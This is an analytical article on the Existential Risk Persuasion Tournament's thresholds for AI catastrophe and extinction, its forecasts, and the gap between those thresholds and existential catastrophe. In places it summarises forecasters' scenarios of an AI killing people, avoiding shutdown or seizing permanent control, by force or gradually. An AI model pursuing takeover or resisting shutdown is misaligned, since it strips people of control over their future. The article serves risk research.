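# Catastrophe and extinction thresholds in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

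## Establish what the two questions asked

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a forecasting tournament about threats to humanity, from June to October 2022. At FRI, the economist Ezra Karger, Josh Rosenberg and the psychologist Philip Tetlock study how people predict rare and distant events. FRI asked specialists and proven generalist forecasters how likely it was that artificial intelligence (AI), nuclear war, disease or natural disaster would kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. In the results, published in 2023, the generalists' median forecast for AI by 2100 was 2.13% for a catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, and the AI specialists' medians were 12% and 3%.

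The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament defined "catastrophe" and "extinction" narrowly. A catastrophe was the death of at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. Extinction meant that humans had died out or that fewer than 5,000 were left. People still quote the tournament's forecasts as "the risk from AI", usually without these definitions.

### The forecasters and their incentives

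The tournament had 169 participants. Hadshar's post on the AI results, written with FRI, gives 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Williams's companion post on biological risks gives 89 superforecasters, which leaves 80 experts. Williams must be right, because Hadshar's table shows 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions.

Superforecasters are generalists whom Tetlock's earlier research identified for their accuracy. In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris 2024), Karger said they had done well over a year or two on questions such as who would win a foreign election or what the price of gold would be. The experts published on a particular risk or worked on it in industry. Only about 30 of them were AI specialists; 30 answered the AI catastrophe question and 29 answered the extinction question.

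The experts were not a random sample of their fields, as the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) acknowledged. Readers commenting on FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quoted two figures from the full report. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which concern about extinction is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Among the experts, 51% dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

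Forecasting had four stages. Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters and experts in teams with other experts, and asked them to revise their forecasts. Next it merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other, and finally each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Everyone had to answer the questions on existential risk, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range ones. Participants explained their forecasts in writing at every stage, producing more than five million words in total. It is unclear how much real argument this produced. One participant, commenting on FRI's announcement, recalled being in a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and sometimes waiting more than a week for a reply.

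FRI paid prizes for persuasive explanations. Rewarding accuracy was harder, because forecasts about 2100 can't be checked before a research grant ends, and nobody would be alive to collect a reward for correctly forecasting extinction. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, the proposal behind the tournament, called for methods to advance long-term debates that stall because there is no reliable way to weigh the competing claims. For dates after 2030, FRI used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers.

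Suppose a participant thinks the chance of some disaster is 1%, and enters that number along with her predictions that the superforecasters will say 0.4% and the experts 3%. Her score depends on how close those two predictions are to the groups' actual forecasts. Her own 1% does not directly affect it. The hope is that people who are good at predicting what other careful thinkers will say are also good at forecasting events. Hadshar reports some evidence of a link with accuracy over short ranges, but whether it holds over decades is unknown.

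### The wording

Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that FRI had spent probably six months on definitions. Earlier writing on AI risk had used the same term for outcomes ranging from people being annoyed by AI to human extinction, and forecasts of such different outcomes cannot be compared. Participants got about three pages defining an AI-caused existential catastrophe.

As Hadshar reports it, the extinction question (number 4 in FRI's list) asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, or leave fewer than 5,000 people alive, by each of three dates: 2030, 2050 and 2100. The forecasts are cumulative, so a forecast for 2100 also covers the years before 2050.

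Question 3, on catastrophe, had the same dates. Hadshar gives only a short form of it, as more than 10% of humans dying within five years. Karger, in speech, said "at least 10%", which makes no practical difference to forecasters, though anyone writing a similar question has to pick one. Hadshar's post also omits the rule for deciding that AI was the cause. The full text, including that rule, is in QuestionInfo.csv, part of the Forecasting Research Institute's *xpt-lib*, the package of code and data behind the tournament report. The same file contains the clarifications the institute sent to forecasters.

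The tournament's parallel question on nuclear weapons shows how FRI handled causation. Nuclear weapons count as the cause if they kill people directly or are a "proximate cause", which FRI defined with a legal "but-for" test: the deaths would not have happened, or been at all likely, but for the substantial involvement of nuclear weapons in the year before. Starvation in a nuclear winter therefore counts. For doubtful cases, FRI suggested imagining that the weapons had unexpectedly failed to work. If the disaster would have been about as likely anyway, the weapons did not cause it. The 10% refers to people alive when the five years begin, so births during the period do not change the threshold. The five years must begin on or after 15 June 2022 and end before the date in the question. Where reasonable people disagree about whether the event has happened, a panel of experts decides.

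A but-for test can attribute a wide range of catastrophes to AI. The tournament's teams discussed AI killing people through engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. Under such a test, a plague that nobody could have designed without AI counts as both an AI catastrophe and an engineered-pathogen catastrophe. Because one event can have several but-for causes, forecasts for separate causes may overlap, and adding them up can count the same deaths twice. FRI asked about total risk in a separate question instead of summing the forecasts for each cause.

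The difficulty has grown since 2022 as AI has become more widely used. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey conducted in May and June of that year, some forecasters argued that AI is now so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others treated the non-AI routes as large risks in their own right. The two groups could expect the same number of deaths and still give different answers because they attribute those deaths to different causes.

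These definitions do not apply to one set of XPT figures. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that human-level AI had arrived by 2070 and then to give the probability of "human extinction", with no further details. Those conditional forecasts often appear next to the main ones, although the question was defined more loosely.

### The thresholds in people

With 8 billion people alive, a catastrophe means about 800 million deaths in five years. A little over 60 million people die in an ordinary year, or just over 300 million in five, so AI would have to kill more than two and a half times as many people as all other causes normally do. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the people then alive over six years, so an AI disaster on that scale would fall far short of the threshold.

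Nearly 4% of the people alive today will die within five years even without a catastrophe. A question about deaths caused by AI excludes these ordinary deaths. But FRI's 2026 survey also asked about a catastrophe from any cause, which it defined as the death within five years of over a tenth of those living when the period began. Taken literally, that definition includes ordinary deaths, so about 500 million additional deaths would be enough to meet the threshold.

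The extinction threshold is far more extreme. Five thousand survivors out of 8 billion is one person in 1.6 million, so 99.99994% of humanity would be gone. According to an analysis of extinction scenarios in Scientific American, a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, which is 160 times the XPT's threshold. Such a plague would count as a catastrophe but not as extinction. The analysts still judged pandemics a plausible extinction threat, though they had in mind a designed combination of pathogens. One of the tournament's teams pointed out that uncontacted peoples alone number about ten thousand.

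### One question inside the other

Every extinction by these rules is also a catastrophe, even though only the catastrophe question requires the deaths to fall within five years. If AI killed people so slowly that humanity never lost 10% of its population in any five-year period, it could not cause extinction by 2100.

AI could not reduce humanity below 5,000 people by the end of 2100 without killing more than 10% of the population within some five-year period. There are slightly fewer than sixteen such periods between mid-2022 and the end of 2100. If AI killed just under 10% of the population in each of sixteen periods, and nobody was born to replace them, about 18.5% (0.9^16) would remain, or about 1.5 billion people. At that pace, falling from 8 billion to 5,000 would take 136 periods, or about 680 years. Even if AI stopped all births and people also died of old age, far more than 5,000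 of those born in 2022 would still be alive in 2100, at age 78.

So, for the same cause and date:

P(extinction) = P(catastrophe) × P(extinction, given a catastrophe)

Every extinction also counts as a catastrophe, so a forecaster who gives extinction a higher probability than catastrophe has made a mistake, whatever she believes about AI. For the same reason, adding the two probabilities would count extinction twice. A forecaster who gives 5% to catastrophe and 1% to extinction thinks there is a 4% chance of a catastrophe that leaves at least 5,000 people alive. Dividing her 1% by her 5% gives a 20% chance that a catastrophe, if it happens, ends in extinction.

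### Where the lines come from

The 10% threshold was in use well before 2022. The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation that funds work on global risks, had used the death of a tenth of the world's population as its threshold for a global catastrophe. Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had asked about a fall in population of more than 10%, and then whether a given catastrophe would reduce the population by 95% or more. Hadshar also lists a survey in which Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom asked about superintelligent AI killing a billion people, which is a similar threshold.

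Others set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and Milan Ćirković counted 10 million deaths as a global catastrophe. In June 2026 a group at MIT published a study in which 272 researchers, policymakers and technologists judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome by late 2030. According to PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* (2026), "catastrophic" meant more than 1 million deaths. The XPT's forecasts for 2030 are all below 1%, but much of the gap may come from the difference in definitions, since the XPT's threshold is 800 times higher.

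| Where the line appears | What counts | At 8 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| MIT study, as PPC Land describes it | More than 1 million deaths | 1 person in 8,000 dies |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million deaths | 1 in 800 dies |
| XPT catastrophe | 10% die within five years | 800 million die |
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | 1 billion deaths | 1 in 8 dies |
| Metaculus, upper line | Population falls by 95% or more | At most 400 million survive |
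| XPT extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | At most 1 in 1.6 million survives |

Defining the outcomes by the number of deaths has advantages. People who disagree about what makes a future worth having can still agree on whether 800 million people have died, and the same measure works for an asteroid, a war and an AI system. A high threshold also excludes events that are terrible but familiar. The drawback is that the XPT's two thresholds are very far apart, so an event that kills 11% of humanity and one that kills 99.99% of it both count as catastrophes but not as extinction.

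The figure of 5,000 is harder to explain, and Hadshar gives no reason for it. The analysis in Scientific American suggests that a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If that is right, 5,000 is not the smallest viable population, and the XPT's "extinction" includes some outcomes from which humanity might recover. This hardly matters in practice, because it is difficult to think of anything that would reliably kill all but 4,000 people without killing them too.

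FRI's reasons for defining the outcomes by deaths are not firmly documented. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* helped to prompt the tournament, defines existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen with most people still alive. Karger described the XPT's two outcomes to Rodriguez and Harris as two types of existential catastrophe, but under Ord's definition the death of a tenth of humanity would not normally be one. When a reader asked why the tournament had left out a permanent loss of human control, a co-author of the AI post replied that they had not been there when FRI set the questions, but guessed that extinction and catastrophe were easier to turn into questions a judge could later rule on. FRI's later experience makes the guess plausible. In a follow-up study, its researchers tried to stay closer to Ord's definition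 but struggled to write satisfactory resolution criteria for an "unrecoverable dystopia" or for the loss of humanity's potential.

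## Compare the forecasts at the two thresholds

Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022. Hadshar reports these medians for AI:

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

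People often confuse the AI forecasts with the forecasts for all causes together. By 2100, the superforecasters' all-cause medians were 9% for catastrophe and 1% for extinction, and the medians across experts in every field were 20% and 6%. Even Karger confused the two sets in the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris. At one point he correctly gave the AI extinction forecasts as 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters, but at another he remembered them as 6% and 1%, which doubles the first figure and multiplies the second by 2.6.

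The superforecasters' median forecasts of extinction from AI, nuclear weapons, disease and natural disasters add up to about 0.47%, less than half of their 1% median for all causes. Medians for separate causes don't have to add up to the median for the total, so the gap doesn't mean that the superforecasters forecast some other, unnamed danger.

### The extinction share

Dividing a group's extinction forecast by its catastrophe forecast gives its extinction share, which is roughly how often an AI catastrophe would end in extinction if the group's medians were right. For 2100:

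- Superforecasters: 0.38 ÷ 2.13 = 0.178, or about 18%
- AI experts: 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25, or 25%

For 2050, the superforecasters' extinction forecast is about 4% of their catastrophe forecast (0.03 ÷ 0.73), while the AI experts' is 22% of theirs (1.1 ÷ 5). For 2030, the shares are 1% and about 6%, though ratios of such tiny forecasts mean little.

Between the 2050 and 2100 forecasts, extinction risk as a share of AI catastrophe risk more than quadruples for the superforecasters but barely changes for the AI experts. The superforecasters' forecasts rise by 1.40 percentage points for catastrophe and 0.35 for extinction, so extinction makes up 25% of the added risk. The experts' forecasts rise by 7 and 1.9 points, a share of 27%. These shares are a rough guide to late-century risk, because a catastrophe that starts before 2050 could lead to extinction afterwards. Still, they suggest that the two groups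 nearly agreed on how likely a late-century AI catastrophe would be to cause extinction.

Their expectations about timing may explain the earlier gap. Karger said in the same interview that the superforecasters expected an advanced AI system in 2060 and the experts expected one in 2046. FRI defined such a system by a long list of capabilities. A superforecaster who imagined an AI catastrophe before 2050 was probably thinking of weaker systems. One team thought weaker systems could cause a catastrophe if used in war, with pathogens, or to run energy and food supplies. Another team argued for a low extinction forecast on the grounds that extinction would probably require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less anything a person can.

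The extinction share may not match what any forecaster believed. Suppose three people forecast a 1%, 2% and 10% chance of catastrophe, and a 0.9%, 0.02% and 0.5% chance of extinction. Their own shares are 90%, 1% and 5%. The median catastrophe forecast is the second person's 2%, and the median extinction forecast is the third person's 0.5%. Dividing the second median by the first gives 25%, which matches none of the three shares. To find the typical forecaster's view, an analyst would have to divide each person's extinction forecast by their catastrophe forecast and then take the median.

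### How far apart the groups were

For 2100, the AI experts' forecast is 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. (These ratios are from Hadshar's table; her text gives them as around four and ten.) The groups therefore disagreed more about extinction in relative terms, but the gap in percentage points is far larger for catastrophe, at about 10 points compared with 2.6 for extinction.

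The ten-point gap in the catastrophe forecasts is useful for deciding how much to spend on preventing AI catastrophes, but ratios are more useful for judging what it would take to change a forecaster's mind. To go from 0.38% to 3% on AI extinction, a superforecaster would need evidence about eight times as likely in a world heading for extinction as in one that isn't. Going from 2.13% to 12% on AI catastrophe would take evidence about six times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't.

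For 2030, the experts' forecasts are 35 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 200 times for extinction, but the gaps are only 0.34 and 0.02 percentage points.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither the experts nor the superforecasters had materially changed the other group's views. But the two groups gave almost identical forecasts, of about 0.004%, for extinction from natural causes such as asteroid strikes. Karger took this as a sign that the experts were not just gloomier about everything. Scientists can use past impacts to estimate how often large asteroids hit the Earth, but they have no comparable record for AI.

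### Which risk comes first

The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were considerably more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, but they thought AI was five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction. The nuclear medians in this table come from *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk*, by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), and the others come from Hadshar and FRI's announcement of the results. FRI asked about pathogens only in a separate survey after the tournament.

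| Cause, by 2100 | Group | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI | AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear weapons | Superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| Nuclear weapons | Nuclear experts | 8% | 0.55% | 7% |
| Engineered pathogens | Superforecasters | 0.8% | 0.01% | 1% |
| Natural pathogens | Superforecasters | 1% | 0.0018% | 0.2% |
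| Other natural causes | Superforecasters | 0.05% | 0.0043% | 9% |
| All causes | Superforecasters | 9% | 1% | 11% |
| All causes | All experts | 20% | 6% | 30% |

Whether superforecasters considered nuclear weapons or AI more dangerous therefore depends on whether the threshold is catastrophe or extinction. The order can also depend on the date. For extinction by 2030, the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons 0.001%, ten times their forecast for AI. For extinction by 2050, they gave AI 0.03% and nuclear weapons 0.01%.

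The experts' median forecasts are highest for AI at both thresholds, but this comparison is weaker because the AI forecasts come from about 30 AI specialists and the nuclear forecasts from 13 nuclear specialists. If people tend to worry most about the danger they study, we can't tell from these medians which danger a single informed person would rank higher.

The order reverses because, by the superforecasters' medians, a nuclear catastrophe has about a 2% chance of ending in extinction and an AI catastrophe about 18%. The forecasters thought some people would survive a nuclear war because a war between great powers would mostly strike the Northern Hemisphere, and nobody would aim at the Arctic tundra or an isolated Pacific island. How many people would die afterwards depends on how badly smoke from burning cities would cool the planet, an effect called "nuclear winter". The Forecasting Research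 Institute suspected that the experts and superforecasters disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the likelihood of a war. The two groups' nuclear forecasts differ by a factor of two for catastrophe and more than seven for extinction.

When FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 and the time of 100 new researchers among the risks, both groups gave AI the largest share of each. After the tournament, FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that was spending nothing on such risks, and the superforecasters put nuclear weapons first and AI second. Hadshar suggests that the superforecasters saw AI as more neglected than nuclear weapons but didn't think it should get the most money overall.

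### Why the forecasts fall between 10% and 5,000

Most of what is known about the forecasters' reasons comes from the teams' written rationales, which Hadshar quotes at length. These are an imperfect guide, because some participants wrote much more than others and unwritten arguments could have influenced the forecasts.

The teams mostly argued that killing nearly everyone would be logistically difficult. One team argued that tracking down all but 5,000 people would take so many resources that an AI would have to be aiming specifically at extinction. Another pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara. Some teams also doubted that an AI would have any reason to hunt down the last survivors. One argued that even the AI in the standard thought experiment, which turns everything it can reach into paperclips, would be unlikely to search every jungle village for raw material. Nor would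 people in such places threaten an AI that was trying to avoid being switched off. Another team compared remote tribes to raccoons, which an AI would also have no reason to exterminate.

These arguments apply only to the 5,000 threshold, since an AI could kill 800 million people without reaching remote places such as the Sahara. One team wrote that humanity would survive the worst imaginable bioweapon as long as a single tribe isolated itself completely. The tournament's threshold slightly weakens that argument. The species may survive through a tribe of a few hundred, but the question would still resolve as extinction because fewer than 5,000 people would be left. Even if all of the world's uncontacted people, about ten thousand, were the only survivors, the deaths of just over half of them would bring the population below the threshold.

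In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, Luisa Rodriguez guessed that extinction becomes more likely than not once the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. One of her calculations illustrates why a scattered population is hard to wipe out. It starts with 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000. If each group has a 99% chance of dying out, independently of the others, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000.

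That result depends heavily on the assumption that the groups are independent, which is reasonable for people struggling to survive after a disaster has ended. The assumption would fail if an AI were still trying to kill them or if the air were changing everywhere. If the groups could only survive or die out together, the chance that all of them died out would be 99%.

Forecasters who thought extinction more likely made much the same point. Some said that an AI could develop technologies nobody has yet thought of. Others described extinction as a side effect. An AI might remove oxygen from the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding, cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or turn the Earth's matter into computing hardware. Rival AIs might wipe people out while fighting each other. In most of these scenarios, even people living in the Sahara would die without the AI needing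 a motive to hunt them.

Side effects on that scale would also count as catastrophes, so they should raise both forecasts by the same number of percentage points. Adding one point to each of the superforecasters' medians for 2100 would raise the catastrophe forecast to 3.13%, the extinction forecast to 1.38%, and the extinction share from 18% to 44%. If its medians are a fair guide, a group with a share of 18% cannot have thought that most AI catastrophes would be of this kind.

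Unforeseen technology matters more for extinction than for catastrophe, because existing weapons might be enough to kill 10% of people but might not be enough to kill everyone. Analysts writing in Scientific American concluded that humanity would most likely survive even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 nuclear warheads.

Other arguments apply at both thresholds. If AGI does not arrive this century, the most extreme scenarios and many of the lesser ones are ruled out. One team expected the armed forces of several nuclear powers to fight a hostile AI while it was still trying to gain control of factories and mines. Another doubted that anyone, however intelligent, could design, build and release a pathogen that killed even 10% of humanity. A forecaster who finds these points convincing should lower both forecasts, but the ratio between them might not change much.

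### What history adds

One team thought history made even a 10% catastrophe very unlikely. The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt worked out a rate in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He took death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, forced labour and natural disasters, and divided each by the world population at the time. Since 1500, 11 events lasting less than a decade had killed at least 1% of humanity, or about 0.02 a year. He also found that frequency fell roughly in proportion to severity, so that events killing 10% should happen a tenth as often, at about 0.002 a year. Over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, that gives

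1 − (1 − 0.002)^78 ≈ 14%

This rate covers all causes and falls between the superforecasters' 9% and the experts' 20%, so neither group's overall catastrophe forecast looks unusual compared with the historical record. The AI experts' 12% is more striking because it is for AI alone, yet it is almost as high as the historical rate for war, famine and disease combined.

The 14% is uncertain, though. At a rate of 0.002 a year, only about one such event should have happened since 1500, so the estimate depends on the pattern among smaller disasters. Steinhardt allowed events to last up to ten years, while the tournament allowed five, so his rate is somewhat too high for the comparison. He also noted that records of early disasters are incomplete and that the decades since about 1960 have been unusually calm.

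The method fails at the extinction threshold. If frequency kept falling in proportion to severity all the way to 100%, humanity would die out about once every 5,000 years, which implies about sixty extinctions in the roughly 300,000 years humans have existed. Counting past extinctions is no better, because the count must be zero for any species that still exists.

The nuclear forecasters had the same difficulty with catastrophe. Most of them put the base rate at zero, and some then used the "rule of three", by which the yearly risk is probably below 3/*n* after *n* years without an event. With 77 years of nuclear weapons, the limit is 3.9% a year. Over 78 years that compounds to about 95%, so the rule barely narrows the range of possible forecasts.

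The extinction rate of other species can serve as a rough base rate for human extinction. Steinhardt gives a fossil record average of about one extinction per species per million years, or 0.008% over 78 years. The superforecasters' forecast for natural causes other than disease, 0.0043%, is close to that. Their forecast for AI, 0.38%, is almost fifty times the fossil rate. The fossil record contains nothing like AI, so any justification for the difference has to come from arguments about AI itself.

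### If AGI arrives by 2070

After the tournament, FRI asked about the risk of extinction if AGI arrives by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully replace human labour, or that transformed the world as profoundly. The 78 superforecasters who answered had given a median of 0.225% for AI extinction by 2100 during the tournament, lower than the 0.38% for all 88 superforecasters. Assuming AGI by 2070, their median for 2100 rose to 1%, and their median for 2200 was 3%. Among the AI experts who answered, the median for 2100 rose from 2% to 6%, and the median for 2200 was 7%.

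FRI changed the question's wording as well as adding the assumption of AGI, so the more than fourfold increase in the superforecasters' forecast of extinction from AI may not be due to AGI alone. The new wording did not mention the 5,000-person threshold, so a strict reader would have counted only the death of everyone, which should lower the forecast. It also did not name AI as the cause, so a literal reader would have included nuclear war, plague and any other cause, which should raise the forecast.

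The second change could matter a lot. In the main tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes by 2100 was 1%, and the experts' was 6%. Each group gave the same median after assuming AGI. Taken literally, the answers could mean that AGI adds nothing to the overall risk. Most participants probably had AI in mind, since the question began with it, but the survey data don't show how they read the question.

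The forecasts are also hard to reconcile if the 1% refers only to AI. The superforecasters' median date for advanced AI was 2060, which implies at least an even chance of it by 2070. Multiplying that chance by 1% gives at least 0.5%, more than twice the 0.225% that the same people had given to extinction from AI. This does not prove that anyone made a mistake, because the tournament's definition of advanced AI differed from the survey's definition of AGI, and medians from separate questions need not be consistent. But it does make the jump from 0.225% to 1% a poor measure of how much the superforecasters thought AGI would add to the danger.

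## Check which bad outcomes the thresholds leave out

Despite its name, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) had no question about existential catastrophe in Ord's sense, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The main objection to its figures is therefore that the catastrophe threshold is too broad, because humanity might recover fully from 800 million deaths, and the extinction threshold is too narrow, because humanity might lose its future to AI systems that took permanent control without killing anyone.

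### What "potential" means

In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves first considers defining humanity's potential as the value of the best future still possible. She rejects this definition with the example of a worldwide dictatorship that has a 1% chance of being overthrown. The best future is still possible, so by this definition no potential has been lost, yet the takeover looks like a clear case of existential catastrophe.

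She prefers to measure expected value, which is the average value of the possible futures, weighted by their probability. An event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests 90% as the "large fraction", though she thinks 50% would also be reasonable.

As a simplification, suppose a future without recovery is worth nothing and a full recovery makes up for all the losses. The fraction of value lost is then the chance that humanity never recovers. Greaves's dictatorship destroys 99% of the value and easily qualifies. A disaster that kills 10% of people qualifies only if humanity is more likely than not to remain ruined forever. That is hard to believe, since Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third or more of its people.

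The extinction threshold, by contrast, excludes too much. Greaves lists several outcomes that could be about as bad as extinction even with many people still alive, including a permanent totalitarian regime and a collapse after which advanced civilisation never returns. Neither would have to bring the population close to the threshold of 5,000.

She also argues that replacement by AI need not be a catastrophe if the AI has the intelligence and capacity for experience that make humans matter, or if it later creates beings whose lives go well. So a judge applying Ord's definition to an AI takeover would have to decide what kind of future is worth having. Counting deaths avoids that problem. Greaves notes that when researchers replace a value-laden definition with a descriptive one, they often narrow it to the cases they consider most important. The XPT's definitions fit that pattern.

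### Would the forecast fall between the two?

A reader of Hadshar's post guessed that a forecast of existential catastrophe would fall somewhere between the XPT's forecasts for catastrophe and extinction. This is only half right. The probability of existential catastrophe has three parts:

P(existential catastrophe) = P(extinction) + P(permanent loss of potential after at least 10% die, without extinction) + P(permanent loss of potential with fewer deaths)

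The XPT counts both extinction and permanent ruin after mass death as catastrophes, so their combined probability can't exceed that of a catastrophe. But a takeover without mass killing meets neither threshold, so the XPT's forecasts don't limit its probability. Suppose a forecaster agrees with the superforecasters' medians for 2100, 2.13% for catastrophe and 0.38% for extinction, but also sees a 3% chance that AI takes permanent control without mass killing. If she thinks this would destroy humanity's potential, her forecast of existential catastrophe is at least 3.38% (3% plus 0.38%), which is higher than her 2.13% for catastrophe.

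An extinction forecast is therefore a minimum for existential risk, except in the far-fetched case where fewer than 5,000 survivors rebuild civilisation. Existential risk could also be higher than a catastrophe forecast.

### The 2023 follow-up

FRI tried a broader definition in a second study, which ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the study, which brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The 11 "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, had all put the probability of extinction from AI below 1% in the XPT. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field, and FRI expected them to forecast more than 10%. FRI began recruiting them through recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study. Participants read background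 material, debated online and held one-to-one video calls with the other side every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" that began before 2100 and lasted at least a million years. A collapse meant either that the world economy produced less than $1 trillion a year, in 2022 dollars, or that the population stayed below 1 million. One sceptic calculated that output that low, more than 99% below today's, would imply the deaths of at least about 85% of humanity. If that is right, even the economic test would leave out a collapse that most people survived.

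The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Because FRI chose people for their disagreement, these figures don't represent the views of experts or superforecasters in general, and they don't update the XPT's estimates.

One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but humans survive, at least for a while. They now gave such a takeover about a 10% chance. Under Ord's definition, this change might not have lowered the forecast at all.

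### How the gap changes with the outcome

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about less extreme outcomes. The ratios and gaps below follow from their medians.

| Outcome caused by AI | Concerned | Sceptics | Ratio | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe by 2100, final forecasts | 20% | 0.12% | 167 | 19.9 |
| More than 60% of humans die within five years, before 2100 | 32% | 1% | 32 | 31 |
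| Any of a wider set of bad outcomes, before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% | 4.6 | 27.4 |
| Any of the wider set, within 1,000 years | 40% | 30% | 1.3 | 10 |

FRI described the two groups' forecasts as closer for 60% deaths than for existential catastrophe. The ratio between the forecasts does fall, from 167 to 32, but the gap in percentage points grows by more than half. Anyone who cites the study to show that milder outcomes narrow the disagreement should say which measure they mean.

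The groups also differed over what would follow mass death. Dividing their existential catastrophe forecasts by their forecasts for 60% deaths gives about 63% for the concerned group and 12% for the sceptics. Dividing the XPT's extinction forecasts for 2100 by its catastrophe forecasts gives much closer figures, 25% for AI experts and 18% for superforecasters. Much of the difference probably comes from FRI's choice of participants.

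The wider set of outcomes included extinction, a fall in population to less than half its 2023 level, and very low well-being. FRI measured well-being by how people rate their own lives from 0 to 10, and set the threshold at 4 for the median country. In 2020–2022, the median country was Bolivia, at about 5.7.

Low well-being accounts for most of the sceptics' 7.6%. Their medians were 4% for misery caused mainly by people misusing AI, as in a global surveillance state, and 2.5% for misery that AI caused without human direction. The concerned group's medians were 2% and 1%. In both cases at least half of humanity would still be alive. Neither XPT threshold was designed to capture these outcomes, which were the bad AI outcomes the sceptics thought most likely this century.

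The two groups nearly agreed on the risk over 1,000 years but disagreed about its timing. The concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, whereas the sceptics gave 12% to the following century and 20% to the years from 2200 to 3023. The outcomes also didn't have to be permanent, since a population that halves can grow back and a miserable society can improve. The 40% and 30% figures are therefore not forecasts of existential catastrophe in Ord's sense.

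### Greenblatt's objection

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thought even the follow-up's definition was much too narrow. Commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, he estimated that the definition covered only about a quarter of the existential catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. He expected the economy to grow enormously after a takeover and saw no reason for it to collapse. He also expected whoever was in power to keep some humans around.

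In one of his scenarios, AIs seize the world by force and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. They leave the survivors perhaps a billionth of all resources, which would still support a very large population. Output rises and the number of humans never drops below 1 million, so the scenario doesn't meet the follow-up's definition. In the XPT, it would count as a catastrophe if at least a tenth of humanity died, but not as extinction.

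In another of his scenarios, people grant AIs legal rights after some negotiation. The AIs compete in the economy, respect most property and gradually earn nearly all the wealth and power without slaughtering anyone. This outcome wouldn't meet either study's definitions. Greenblatt acknowledged that some people might not think it so bad, since everyone now alive could live a full and comfortable life. He counted it because AIs that don't represent human interests would control the long-run future.

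A forecaster who accepted Greenblatt's estimate of a quarter and gave 20% under FRI's definition would have to give about 80% to existential catastrophe from AI takeover. But the quarter is only one person's estimate, and Greenblatt noted that the concerned group seemed to disagree with him.

He later estimated that, if AI takes over, there is about a 25% chance of human extinction within 300 years. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* (2026) mostly agreed with that estimate, and put the chance of a takeover in the next ten years at 35%. Multiplying the two gives about a 9% chance of extinction. The same person could therefore honestly report the risk from AI as 35%, counting any takeover, or as 9%, counting only extinction.

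FRI replied that it had trouble writing resolution criteria for Ord's definition, and that its concerned advisers had thought extinction and unrecoverable collapse would cover enough of what worried them. FRI also said a very large gap remained when it asked about 60% of humans dying. It added that the milder threshold seemed to make little difference to which short-term questions would best explain the disagreement, though it had collected only a little data on this.

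This is a fair answer to the violent scenario but not to the peaceful one, because the 60% question still counts deaths. The survey of wider outcomes doesn't help either, because an AI takeover that left people numerous and rating their lives above 8 out of 10 would fall into its best category, to which the concerned group gave 38%.

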